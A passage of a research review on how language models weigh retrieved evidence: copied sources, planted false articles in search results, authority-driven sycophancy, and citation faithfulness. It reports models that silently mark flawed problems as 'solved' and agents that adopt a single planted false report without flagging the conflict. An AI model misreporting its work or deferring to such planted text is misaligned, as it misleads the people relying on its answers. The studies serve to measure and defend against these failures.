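The answer format can also hide what a model noticed. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems that one changed value or assumption had made impossible. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra each rejected all 30. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 of their combined 90, but in 11 of those 12 replies the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem and marked the original as "solved". Those 11 replies are closer to reporting failures than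 to misplaced reliance, because the model had set the bad value aside.

In a later test of four Claude models, Yang and Wang replaced the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12, and its score on the valid versions rose slightly. The other three models solved fewer valid problems than before, a drop similar to the one the checklist caused in Opus and Sonnet. In their chats, Pradhan and Goley asked for one number and a brief explanation, with no separate place to report that a source's statistics were impossible.

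Pradhan and Goley suggest that the lasting remedy is training on material with some false premises. Nobody has tested that on planted statistical flaws, but training can change how a model weighs evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the probability of biological hypotheses as real experimental results arrived one at a time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol distinguished likely hypotheses from unlikely ones fairly well, but their probabilities scored no better than answering 50% every time, and they changed their estimates more than the results justified. A smaller open model trained on such cases, with rewards for accurate probabilities, beat both. When Igoe and colleagues left one area of biology out of the training, the model's probabilities in that area stayed reasonably calibrated, but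 it lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses there were true.

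## Repetition, order and style of evidence

A model can assess every document correctly and still end up overconfident by counting one of them twice. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source that is right 70% of the time supports it. The odds are now 7 to 3 in its favour, a probability of 0.70. If a second, independent source with the same record also supports the claim, the odds multiply:

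(7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9, a probability of 49/58, or about 0.84.

If the second source had copied the first, it would have agreed whether or not the first was right, so its agreement would add no information and the probability would stay at 0.70.

### What makes a source independent

Multiplying the odds is valid only if the sources err independently, meaning that, whether the claim is true or false, an error by one source does not make an error by the other more likely. Independent sources still agree most of the time, because both are usually right. Sources are not independent when their errors share a cause, such as one press release behind two articles.

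*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives a practical test that counts how many times the evidence behind the cited sources was separately gathered. Two reporters who did their own interviews at one event count as two, and a repost adds nothing. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) point out that the count depends on the claim, since two articles can rely on the same measurement for one claim and on separate evidence for another.

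Dependence also comes in degrees. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measure it as the correlation δ between whether one report is correct and whether the other is. For two agreeing reports that are each right with probability r, and an even prior, this gives

P(claim) = [r² + δr(1 − r)] / [r² + (1 − r)² + 2δr(1 − r)]

With r = 0.70, the result is 0.84 when δ is 0, 0.78 when δ is 0.3, and 0.70 when δ is 1.

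Copies are common in the news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. In a labelled sample, about a fifth of the matches were false, mostly because of shared login pages and templates. The search also missed copies because it covered only 28% of the collection and couldn't detect rewritten articles.

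A model that says independent confirmation makes a claim more credible, and then becomes more confident after reading a copy, isn't following its own norm. In medicine, the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing clinical evidence, makes this norm explicit by treating the study as the unit of evidence, however many papers report it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on trials of a migraine drug. When asked which of two papers came from a trial independent of an initial trial, the model chose correctly in all ten calls. But in five separate calls, when it had to combine the initial trial's main report with a later analysis of the same trial, it marked the later analysis as independent corroboration in all five.

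The same error occurred with an asthma drug and a kidney drug. Repeated calls used identical inputs, so the results cover only three cases. The "independent corroboration" mark is also a self-report, so the result shows a conflict between two of the model's statements and doesn't measure how much the second paper changed its verdict. Instructing the model to group papers by trial reduced the error from four calls in five to none in each of two later cases.

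### Repeating a claim against a better source

Schuster and colleagues measured how much repetition changes models' answers. They reused their tables about invented people and places, and paired a value from a government agency with a different value from social media users. These two sources were at the top and bottom of the models' credibility order. The researchers then added support for the social media value in three ways.

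| Support for the social media value | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.90 points |
| One user, with the table shown twice | 30.04 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.17 points |

In the first two arrangements, all 13 models switched to the social media value. In the third, they kept to the agency's.

Switching isn't always a mistake. If each user is right 70% of the time and the agency 80%, two independent users who agree should beat the agency, with a probability of about 0.58. One user shown twice should lose, with a probability of about 0.37. The models did the reverse for two of the arrangements. They treated one user's repeated table almost like a second witness and gave very little weight to a second witness named in the same heading. (Identical tables might suggest that one user copied the other,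 but that applies equally to the first arrangement.)

Models usually favored the repeated table even when it was marked "No source available" and the other table had a named source. The effect was stronger when neither table had a source, so source labels slightly reduce the effect of repetition.

The third arrangement suggests that the number of separate blocks of text matters as well as the number of times the claim appears. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving four small models the same 160 words from one document, either as one record or as four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported, relative to the opposite answer, by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four documents into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points. Many RAG systems cut long pages into passages before searching them, so a page could gain influence just because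 the software returned it in four pieces.

### Telling or training a model to discount copies

Schuster and colleagues instructed the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer, and ended the instruction with "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved the models' preferences back towards the agency, and often, rightly, by more when one user was repeated than when two users agreed. But only the largest Llama model fully recovered the preferences it had without repetition.

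Fine-tuning worked better. They trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to answer prompts containing a repeated table as the original model had answered them without the repeat. The training minimised

0.2 × D(original, no repeat; tuned, no repeat) + 0.8 × D(original, no repeat; tuned, repeat),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term preserves the old preferences and the second removes the effect of repetition. The training examples used only newspapers and private people as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users.

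This, together with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% (from 45.9 to 9.55 points) when an agency was compared with a table with no source. The model's preference for the agency fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, which is 72.5% of its original size. When the agency was compared with social media users, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

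The tuned model also became less responsive to agreement between two different users in separate tables. If those users really are independent, it may now give their agreement too little weight. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that simply deleting duplicates would have worked in their experiment, but real collections are harder to clean.

Metales and colleagues tested both approaches on news. They showed models reports from invented outlets that made false claims about invented people, and asked whether each claim was true. In one condition, they added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

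| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies with note | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models accepted the claim far more often after three copies of a report than after one, and the note made no significant difference for them. They accepted it less often after ten copies than after three, so acceptance did not simply rise with the number of copies, although some of phi4's drop came from answers that ran past the length limit. For Gemini Pro, the rise from one report to three copies was not significant, but it accepted the claim every time when the three reports were worded differently.

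The note seems to have made Gemini Pro overcorrect. Three copies of a report should be as convincing as one, and the model accepted 64% of claims after one report. Most of this overcorrection comes from forcing a choice between true and false. When Gemini Pro could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report and none with the note.

Removing copies before the model reads them doesn't require the model to follow a note. In a test that inserted claims into real articles, showing only one report from each group of copies cut phi4's acceptance of false claims from 57–67% to 9%, and Llama's from 56–62% to 7%. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama. Comparing wording detected none of the articles that language models had rewritten, so Metales and colleagues added a check for new names of people, places and organisations.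 This caught most machine rewrites but only 17% of ordinary articles derived from the same source.

### Newer models can do the calculation

Shao and colleagues tested whether models can weigh dependent reports when the prompt states exactly how dependent they are. Each problem had three reports from each of two sources, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but 3 of 5,952 answers.

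Other models badly overcounted repeated reports. Three reports that simply repeated the same source should have counted as one, but Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports, Qwen2.5-32B 3.4 and Gemma-3-27B 5.5. Starting from an even prior, Haiku's weight would imply a probability of 0.86 instead of 0.65, and Gemma's would imply 0.97.

An instruction to count each source once improved Haiku's answers in that case. It made them worse when the reports shared a source label but erred independently, because Haiku then discarded good evidence. Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly and also got worse, since they had been right without it. In ordinary use, the strongest models may therefore have difficulty mainly in finding out which documents depend on which, since search results rarely include that information.

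### Paraphrases and distinct documents in GroupQA

Naphade studied repetition with real web text. The GroupQA dataset contains 1,635 yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 documents. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the documents came from Google searches for both answers. Two models labelled which answer each document supported. Naphade checked 100 of these labels by hand and agreed with 99. Every question has at least one document supporting each answer.

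For 200 questions, Naphade added up to ten documents that contradicted the model's initial answer, stopping if the answer changed. The documents were either distinct or paraphrases of a single one.

| Model | Answers flipped: distinct | Answers flipped: paraphrases | Documents per flip: distinct | Documents per flip: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
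| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases flipped more answers in every model, which Naphade interprets as a preference for redundant over independent evidence. That conclusion is too strong because the average question has only four or five documents on each side, so the distinct documents would often run out well before ten, while a model can write any number of paraphrases. The paraphrases were also machine-written, and Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favoured machine-written text.

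The average number of documents per flip suggests the opposite, that paraphrases are less persuasive than distinct documents, but this comparison isn't fair either. The average covers only the answers that flipped, and paraphrases flipped more answers. If the additional answers were the most resistant, they would raise the average for paraphrases even if each paraphrase was as persuasive as a distinct document.

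The paraphrase column supports a narrower conclusion. If additional paraphrases had no effect, every answer that flipped would do so at the first version, and the average would be 1. The average was between 1.67 and 2.24, so many answers must have changed only after the model read the same argument again in other words. The model therefore double counted the argument, regardless of which kind of document is more persuasive overall.

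Repetition had less effect when the model started with one document on each side. In Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents kept more of their influence than paraphrases, but in smaller models paraphrases sometimes still had a stronger effect. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ross and colleagues (2026) on invented facts, in which duplicates and paraphrases barely improved the accuracy of answers, while diverse documents improved it a lot. The two results are compatible, since repetition can change a model's answers without making them more accurate.

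### Order

Multiplying odds gives the same result in any order, so the order of a fixed set of documents shouldn't affect the answer. In GroupQA, it had a small effect. With one document on each side, all the models were more likely to keep their initial answer when the document that agreed with it came first. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 3.5%.

The same model had a strong position bias in Schuster and colleagues' tables. A likely reason is that two equally plausible dates give a model no other basis for choosing, while two web documents contain arguments. The 3.5% is therefore a poor guide to how much order matters when the evidence is evenly matched.

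### Relevance and signs of scientific care

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) first reported the often-repeated finding that a text's relevance to the question influences models more than whether it looks scientifically careful. They collected web paragraphs on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and paired each paragraph with several from the other side. A paragraph's win rate is how often the model's answer agreed with it.

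They then edited paragraphs and compared the effect of each edit with that of a neutral one, which added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more objective, generally made no difference or lowered the win rate. The win rate rose substantially when they added an opening line saying the text was about the question, or a sentence that made the paragraph's position obvious.

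Ignoring the added references may have been sensible. Another language model, Claude Instant, inserted them without doing any new research, so they gave no reason to believe the paragraph. The relevance edits added no evidence either, so their success is more worrying, though some may have worked by making the paragraph easier to understand.

Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate how convincing each paragraph was, from 1 to 5. The ratings had little correlation with the win rates, an early case where stated and revealed reliance differed.

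Later work has narrowed the finding in two ways. Wan and colleagues removed web addresses and dates, so their results can't show that models ignore credibility in general, and the experiments with named sources show that models don't. Signs of scientific care can also matter a great deal, as they did for the analyst in Pradhan and Goley's workplace chats. The results may differ because the method and statistics in those chats were part of the evidence for a numerical estimate, whereas Wan and colleagues added references to an existing argument.

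The finding about relevance has had less scrutiny. Wan and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 and other models of that period, and GPT-4 was already an exception, showing no strong link between a paragraph's similarity to the question and its win rate. None of the later experiments described here repeated the edits on current models, so it is unclear whether an opening line that restates the question would still raise a web page's win rate.

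## Deference to retrieved text and when it is justified

Sycophancy usually means agreeing with the user, but some researchers now also use the word for agreeing with documents or third parties. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) includes agreement with an answer from any person or source, whereas *DRNoise* (2026) limits the word to agreement with a user's stated views.

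Agreeing with a user's mistake is a fault, but changing an answer after reading a page is often the purpose of searching. It becomes a fault, called deference to retrieved text, when the model adopts a document's claim with more confidence than the document's reliability warrants. The two faults can be hard to separate when a user pastes in an article, since the model might be yielding to either the user or the article.

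### Obedience, testimony and excess

A model may repeat a document's claim because its prompt tells it to. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested a strict prompt that told the model to use only the supplied text and ignore what it already knew. A model that repeats a misprint from the text under that prompt has followed its instructions, and the fault lies with the prompt or the document. Even the study's standard prompt, "Use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question", encourages the model to rely on the text, so experiments with such prompts partly measure instruction-following.

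A model may also treat the document as testimony, meaning evidence from a source that is usually right. In the earlier example, the model updates on testimony when it follows an official page on a changed tax rate.

The remaining case is deferring to a source more than it warrants, as when models accepted an analyst's impossible statistics. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, recall that in May 2024 a search engine displayed advice to add glue to pizza sauce, based on a comment in a forum thread that was a joke rather than a claim about cooking.

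The answer looks the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter has to vary the instruction and the source's reliability, and check whether the answer changes by the right amount.

### How far a source should move a model

Bayes' rule gives the right amount. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and a model is 80% sure of A. It then reads a source that supports B. If such sources are right with probability r, and their errors are independent of the model's, then

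P(A after reading) = 0.8(1 − r) / [0.8(1 − r) + 0.2r]

- With r = 0.6, this is 0.32 / 0.44, or 73%. The model should become less confident but still answer A.
- With r = 0.9, it is 0.08 / 0.26, or 31%. The model should switch to B.

The break-even point for deferring to the source is r = 0.8, where the source is exactly as reliable as the model. Here, r is the source's reliability on claims like the one in question. For example, a good medical website is a poor guide when it gives a dose ten times the usual size, because a misprint is the most likely explanation.

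Now suppose a model answers 1,000 such questions, is right on 800, and reads one source for each.

| Source's reliability | Disagreements | Model right | Source right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 440 | 320 | 120 |
| 90% | 260 | 80 | 180 |

A model that switches at every disagreement changes its answer 100% of the time with both sets of sources, but it loses 200 correct answers with the weaker set and gains 100 with the better one. The rate therefore doesn't measure deference unless the experimenter also knows how reliable the sources are and how sure the model was.

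The rate also needs a baseline. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B three false passages on questions they could answer from memory, and they lost the correct answer 57% and 56% of the time. That sounds dramatic, but with three ordinary Wikipedia passages they still lost it 38% and 42% of the time. The false content accounts for only the difference, 19 and 15 points. (An automatic search chose the Wikipedia passages, and some may not have contained the answer.)

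### Do models follow the rule?

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, with 13 models and about 670,000 trials, in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a named news site gave a certain figure, and asked again. The figures ranged from one third to three times the true value, and the 132 sites varied in reliability.

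The models barely distinguished between sites. The correlation between a site's reliability and how far the model moved was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model, including GPT-5. When a prompt made the models rate each site first, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with an index built from expert ratings, and how far they moved correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. The models could therefore partly identify reliable sites, but they used this ability only in part, even when they had just rated the sites.

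The study's standard that a model should never change a correct first answer when contradicted is harder to defend, because a model can't check which of its answers are correct. The study labels such changes "sycophantic caves" (8.2% of all trials). But if a model's confidence is 80% and the contradicting source is right 90% of the time, the model should switch, even though it will sometimes lose a correct answer by doing so. Some of the changes labeled as caves were probably justified by the information the model had.

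Two other studies compare models directly with Bayesian standards. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) measured how much weight models gave a figure from a reliable source and from an unreliable one. Gemma-3-27B initially gave both full weight (1.00), while Qwen3.8-27B gave the reliable source 0.88 and the unreliable one 0.74. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, found that an irrelevant passage lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence on science questions from 0.85 to 0.71, although irrelevant evidence should change nothing. A contradicting passage lowered it only to 0.83. These averages are hard to interpret because they record confidence in the answer the model gave after reading, which may differ from its original answer.

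### ClashEval and the models of 2024

ClashEval was an early attempt to measure both kinds of error together. Wu and colleagues took 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, altered the answer in each supporting document, and compared six models' replies with and without the altered document.

When the document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the document was right and the model was wrong, all six models kept their own answer only 4–7% of the time.

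The models followed documents selectively. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine in agitated patients, which is 30 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It accepted the dose in a document altered to give 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Models also followed documents less often when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer. On the type of question where this relationship was steepest, each 10-point rise in that probability lowered the rate of following the document by about 4.5 points. Both tendencies are in the direction Bayes' rule requires.

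The 61% figure became the best-known result, but it is weak evidence of excessive deference, though people often cite it as proof. The prompt told the model to use the document, which was a lightly altered page from a respectable source such as the Associated Press or a medical reference site. GPT-4o answered only 47% of the questions correctly without a document, and a model with that accuracy is usually right to follow such a page. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their documents contained far more errors than ordinary ones do.

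### One false article at the top of the results

A search agent can look for more evidence, which is better than choosing between its memory and one page. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether agents do this. They generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching. In the altered condition, the agent's first search returned one false article above the ordinary results. All the true articles remained available, the agent could use its tools for up to 100 rounds, and the prompt told it to be sceptical and compare sources.

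| Model | Correct, ordinary results | Correct, false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

GPT-5 hardly searched any further, averaging 6.61 tool calls instead of 6.45, and the models' stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy collapsed.

In one example, the question is what the maximum penalty is under an invented law. Four articles put it at $2.5 million. The one false article, from a site with low credibility, puts it at $8.7 million and cites a study that doesn't exist. GPT-4o read only the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and gave the same wrong answer.

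By the Bayesian standard, that is a clear error. Even if the false article's site were right 90% of the time and the other four only 70%, the odds would favour $2.5 million by (7/3)⁴ to 9, or about 3.3 to 1. The false article cleverly claims that the lower figure comes from an early draft of the law. If that were true, the four articles could all share one mistake, and their agreement would count for much less. But nothing else in the collection supported this claim, and a further search could have shown that.

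Shah and Ozgur also gave people 50 questions from one world, with the same search tool. Participants scored 98% with ordinary results and 93% with the false article at the top. Shah and Ozgur use this result only to argue that the task is solvable, and it supports that claim. The exact figures are less reliable, because 50 answers marked right or wrong cannot give a score of 93%. Participants also apparently saw each question in both conditions, so some may have remembered the true answer.

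### A direct claim against scattered records

DRNoise has 100 tasks whose answers take effort to find. One asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on a given date and delivered all its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, but the agent can infer it from vendor lists, certificates and delivery records, and two separate sets of records lead to the same supplier. The altered condition adds one ordinary-looking trade review that names the wrong supplier.

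| Model | Correct without the false report | Correct with it | Correct answers replaced by the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |

The last column is the most informative because it covers only tasks that the same agent had solved without the false report, and it excludes other kinds of wrong answer.

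These agents did search less when the false report was present. GPT-5.4's average fell from 7.1 searches to 4.5, and the share of tasks on which it retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. That suggests two possible faults, which *DRNoise* separates with a simple formula:

P(false answer) = (1 − q) × d₀ + q × d₁

Here q is the chance that the agent finds evidence refuting the report before it stops, d₀ is the chance of a false answer if it doesn't, and d₁ is the chance if it does.

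When the experimenters put all the records in GPT-5.4's input along with the false report, it gave the false answer only 8% of the time. In the search version, it did so 84% of the time in the run used for these comparisons. If d₁ were also 8% during a search, q could be at most about 0.17, meaning the agent found the refuting evidence in at most about one task in six. Most of the failures would then come from stopping the search too early. Accepting a trade review is reasonable for someone who has seen nothing against it, but a careful researcher would have kept looking. However, d₁ may be higher than 8% in a real search, because in two of the three failures the researchers examined closely, the agent had already seen a refutation.

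A general instruction to verify the evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12% to 28%. Two prompts with specific instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 67% and 64%. Because those two prompts describe the trap, their results show what the model can do rather than how it would behave without that hint.

The agent replaced 84% of its correct answers after reading the false report. Rewriting the report as a hedged, anonymous forum post lowered that rate to 54%, while rewriting it as an official audit report left it almost unchanged at 83%. The agent took some account of the source, but it still gave up more than half of its correct answers for the forum post.

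A retrieved document can mislead a model even when it is true. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, added true documents that answered a slightly different question from the one asked. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and by as much as 17.3 points. Checking whether a source is reliable would not prevent this mistake, because the source is right about its own subject.

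### When the right response is to give no answer

When no good evidence is available, an agent should say so. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search tool of 12 agents with a language model that wrote one document per search. They separately varied whether the document was relevant, whether it was true and whether it came from a trustworthy-looking site.

When every document was true but appeared on a site listed as misleading or fake, Search-R1, a small open agent, stayed at 78–80% correct and abstained no more often than before. GPT-5-mini on its low reasoning setting abstained in 22.5% of runs, up from 14.0%. Search-R1's behaviour looks better on accuracy alone because the documents were true. But the agent had no way of knowing whether they were true, and its behaviour would look much worse if they were false.

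Rousseau and colleagues therefore also use a reliability-aware score. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining (or running out of searches) earns 1 − ρ, where ρ is the product of the shares of trustworthy, relevant and true documents. With one of these three shares reduced to zero, GPT-5-mini on low and Search-R1 answered similar shares of questions correctly, 41% and 35%. Their reliability-aware scores were 0.90 and 0.37, because GPT-5-mini mostly declined to answer where Search-R1 guessed. The score strongly favors abstaining, since an agent that never answered would earn a perfect 1 in those conditions.

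False documents did more damage than irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR, another small agent, abstained in 38% of runs when the documents were irrelevant but in only 15% when they were relevant but false. Rousseau and colleagues suspect that rewarding agents only for the final answer during training makes them brittle. *EchoSpec* (2026) likewise cites earlier evidence that reinforcement fine-tuning makes models less likely to refuse.

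An agent can look resistant to misinformation simply because it already knows the answer. When given only false documents, GPT-5-mini on its medium setting still answered 60% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia topics. Accuracy fell almost to zero on BrowseComp-Plus, which has harder questions that models can't answer from memory.

### Newer models and silent adoption

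Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) report the newest general test in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They selected 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that each of the five models tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.6-27B, answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They then gave the models an encyclopedia-style article supporting a plausible wrong answer.

Models adopted the wrong answer from the retrieved text in most cases. They resisted it much more often on FaithEval, an older benchmark whose false claims are easier to spot. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answer most often. Models pointed out the conflict between the text and their own answer in only about a third of replies, and models that pointed it out were much more likely to keep the right answer.

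Some of these changes may be justified by the Bayesian standard. A model that is 80% sure of its answer should defer to an encyclopedia that is right 95% of the time, but it should still have some doubt. Presenting its answer as settled would be misleading in either of the earlier calculations (73% and 31%). Failing to mention the conflict is therefore a fault even when it is reasonable to adopt the article's claim.

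In more realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from the false article, GPT-5.4 tended to complete the task and correct the error, while Sonnet 5 more often refused when the stakes were high. None of the five models became consistently more cautious as the risk rose. Even newer models may do better, as GPT-6 Sol did in the fictional disputes described earlier, where the prompt included each source's record.

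### Medical rank and what happens inside the model

Joswin and colleagues studied how a person's rank changes a model's answer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, followed by a hint that someone thinks a certain wrong option is correct. The hint described this person as a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician.

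On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, accuracy with the physician's hint fell to 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma. The drop shrank with each step down in rank, and the first-year student's hint had almost no effect. The study compares these figures with a baseline of about 60%, which is the models' accuracy on all the questions. The baseline for this subset is 100%, so the drop is larger than the comparison suggests.

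It is less clear whether this deference is a fault. Bayes' rule requires giving a physician more weight than a first-year student. A model that gets 60% of exam questions right should usually defer to anyone who gets more than 60%, and a physician plausibly does. The experiment didn't measure the models' confidence on each question, so it can't show how much of the deference was excessive.

To find where the change happens, Joswin and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at each layer into the answer it would give at that point. The hinted option overtook the correct one at a late layer (17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma, 29 in Qwen). They then trained probes to read the correct option from the model's internal state when no hint was given. In Gemma, on questions where the physician's hint changed the answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%,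 below the 25% expected from guessing.

The evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the hint erases the model's knowledge. A probe trained on correctly answered questions may only learn to predict which letter the model is about to choose. If so, when the hint changes that letter, the probe will output the new one and score below chance, even if the model retains the knowledge. In one of their own examples, the model had the relevant medical knowledge but failed to apply it. Asked to reason step by step about a patient with diabetes, Gemma correctly worked out that the patient's bicarbonate would be low, then chose the physician's option, which has it high.

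A hint on a question changes the model's internal state. Adding that change back into the model on the same question without the hint reproduced 63–82% of the answer switches, while adding the average change over all questions reproduced at most 7%. This suggests that, at least in these three small models, there is no single "trust the expert" signal that a developer could turn down.

### Ignoring a correct document

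A model can also fail by keeping a wrong answer when a correct document contradicts it. This failure is easy to overlook because the model would have given the same answer without searching. It matters most for facts that have changed since training.

Some proposed defences against false documents can also make a model reject accurate ones. *FutureBench* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model "Your own knowledge takes precedence over the provided context" and that any context that contradicts it is probably wrong. A model that followed this prompt would reject every correct update to something it had learned.

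Wu and colleagues measured an example of the trade-off in ClashEval. They tried a correction that compares the model's confidence with and without the document, each relative to its usual level, and keeps the more confident answer. The table converts their results into error rates for each kind of case.

| Model | Followed a wrong document | Ignored a correct document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% → 21% | 4% → 17% |
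| GPT-3.5 | 63% → 22% | 6% → 29% |
| Llama-3 | 53% → 22% | 4% → 38% |

Overall accuracy improved because half the test cases had a wrong document. If only one document in twenty were wrong, the correction would do more harm than good in all three models. Ashkinaze and colleagues saw the reverse when they told models to combine old and new evidence in a Bayesian way. The models gave more weight to reliability, but also updated too much overall and gave up more correct answers.

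Pham Van and Tran explain why such trade-offs are hard to avoid. If a fraction π of documents are right, any method that doesn't adjust to π has an average score of

S(π) = π × (score on right documents) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong documents)

A method's average score changes linearly with π, the share of retrieved documents that are right, so a method that gains on wrong documents by losing on right ones helps only below some value of π. Suppose a method scores 70 with right documents and −70 with wrong ones, where the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its average is 56 if 90% of documents are right and −28 if 30% are. A model that ignores documents scores the same at every π, about −1 for the Qwen model tested, so it does worse than this method at 90% and better at 30%.

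None of the thirteen existing methods tested did well with both right and wrong documents. One of them, AdaCAD, gives a document more influence the more it disagrees with the model, although the size of the disagreement doesn't show which of the two is wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, AdaCAD had the best score of any method when documents were right. When documents were wrong, on questions the model could answer from memory, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 20% for the unmodified model.

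Their own system estimates how reliable each remembered fact is and lets the operator set π. It beat the best of the thirteen at every mixture of right and wrong documents, by up to 26 points. However, they gave it the true value of π, which an operator would have to estimate. It also had no advantage on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

Training has the same problem. If every training example pairs a correct memory with a false document, a model can earn a perfect reward by ignoring documents. *ReCon* (2026) tries to prevent this by first checking what the model answers without documents. Where the model is right, the training examples can include documents that contradict it, and where it is wrong, they always include at least one that supports the correct answer. A model that always follows documents or always ignores them will then fail on some examples. But the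 mix of examples still teaches the model how often to expect a false document, and it should expect far fewer in a company's checked internal files than on the open web.

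## Citations: supporting a sentence and having been used for it

Readers can take a citation to mean that the cited document supports the sentence (citation correctness) or that the model used the document to produce the sentence (citation faithfulness). Each meaning needs its own test.

### Four combinations

The chicken question can produce all four combinations of these properties.

| | The model used the page | The model did not use the page |
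|---|---|---|
| **The page supports the sentence** | The model takes 74 °C from the government page and cites it. | The model remembers 74 °C and cites the government page because it agrees. |
| **The page does not support the sentence** | The page gives 63 °C for beef steaks. The model misreads this as the figure for chicken, answers 63 °C and cites the page. | The model remembers 74 °C and cites a page of chicken recipes that gives no temperature. |

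Both cases in the right-hand column are post-rationalization, where the model reaches an answer first and then attaches a citation that seems to fit. A reader who opens the cited page can catch the recipe citation but not the government one, because the government page agrees with the answer.

The distinction comes from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, an earlier version of the paper with the warning about misplaced trust. Their formal definition requires a faithful citation to be correct, so a citation of the misread beef page would not count as faithful, although their illustration of the four cases includes one like it. Keeping correctness and faithfulness separate seems more useful, because misreading a page and not using it are different faults.

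Some systems write an answer first and then search for pages to cite. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, and the citations in Ding and colleagues' trust experiment were of this kind. Other systems generate each citation along with its sentence, so the citation can be faithful but isn't guaranteed to be.

### The planting test

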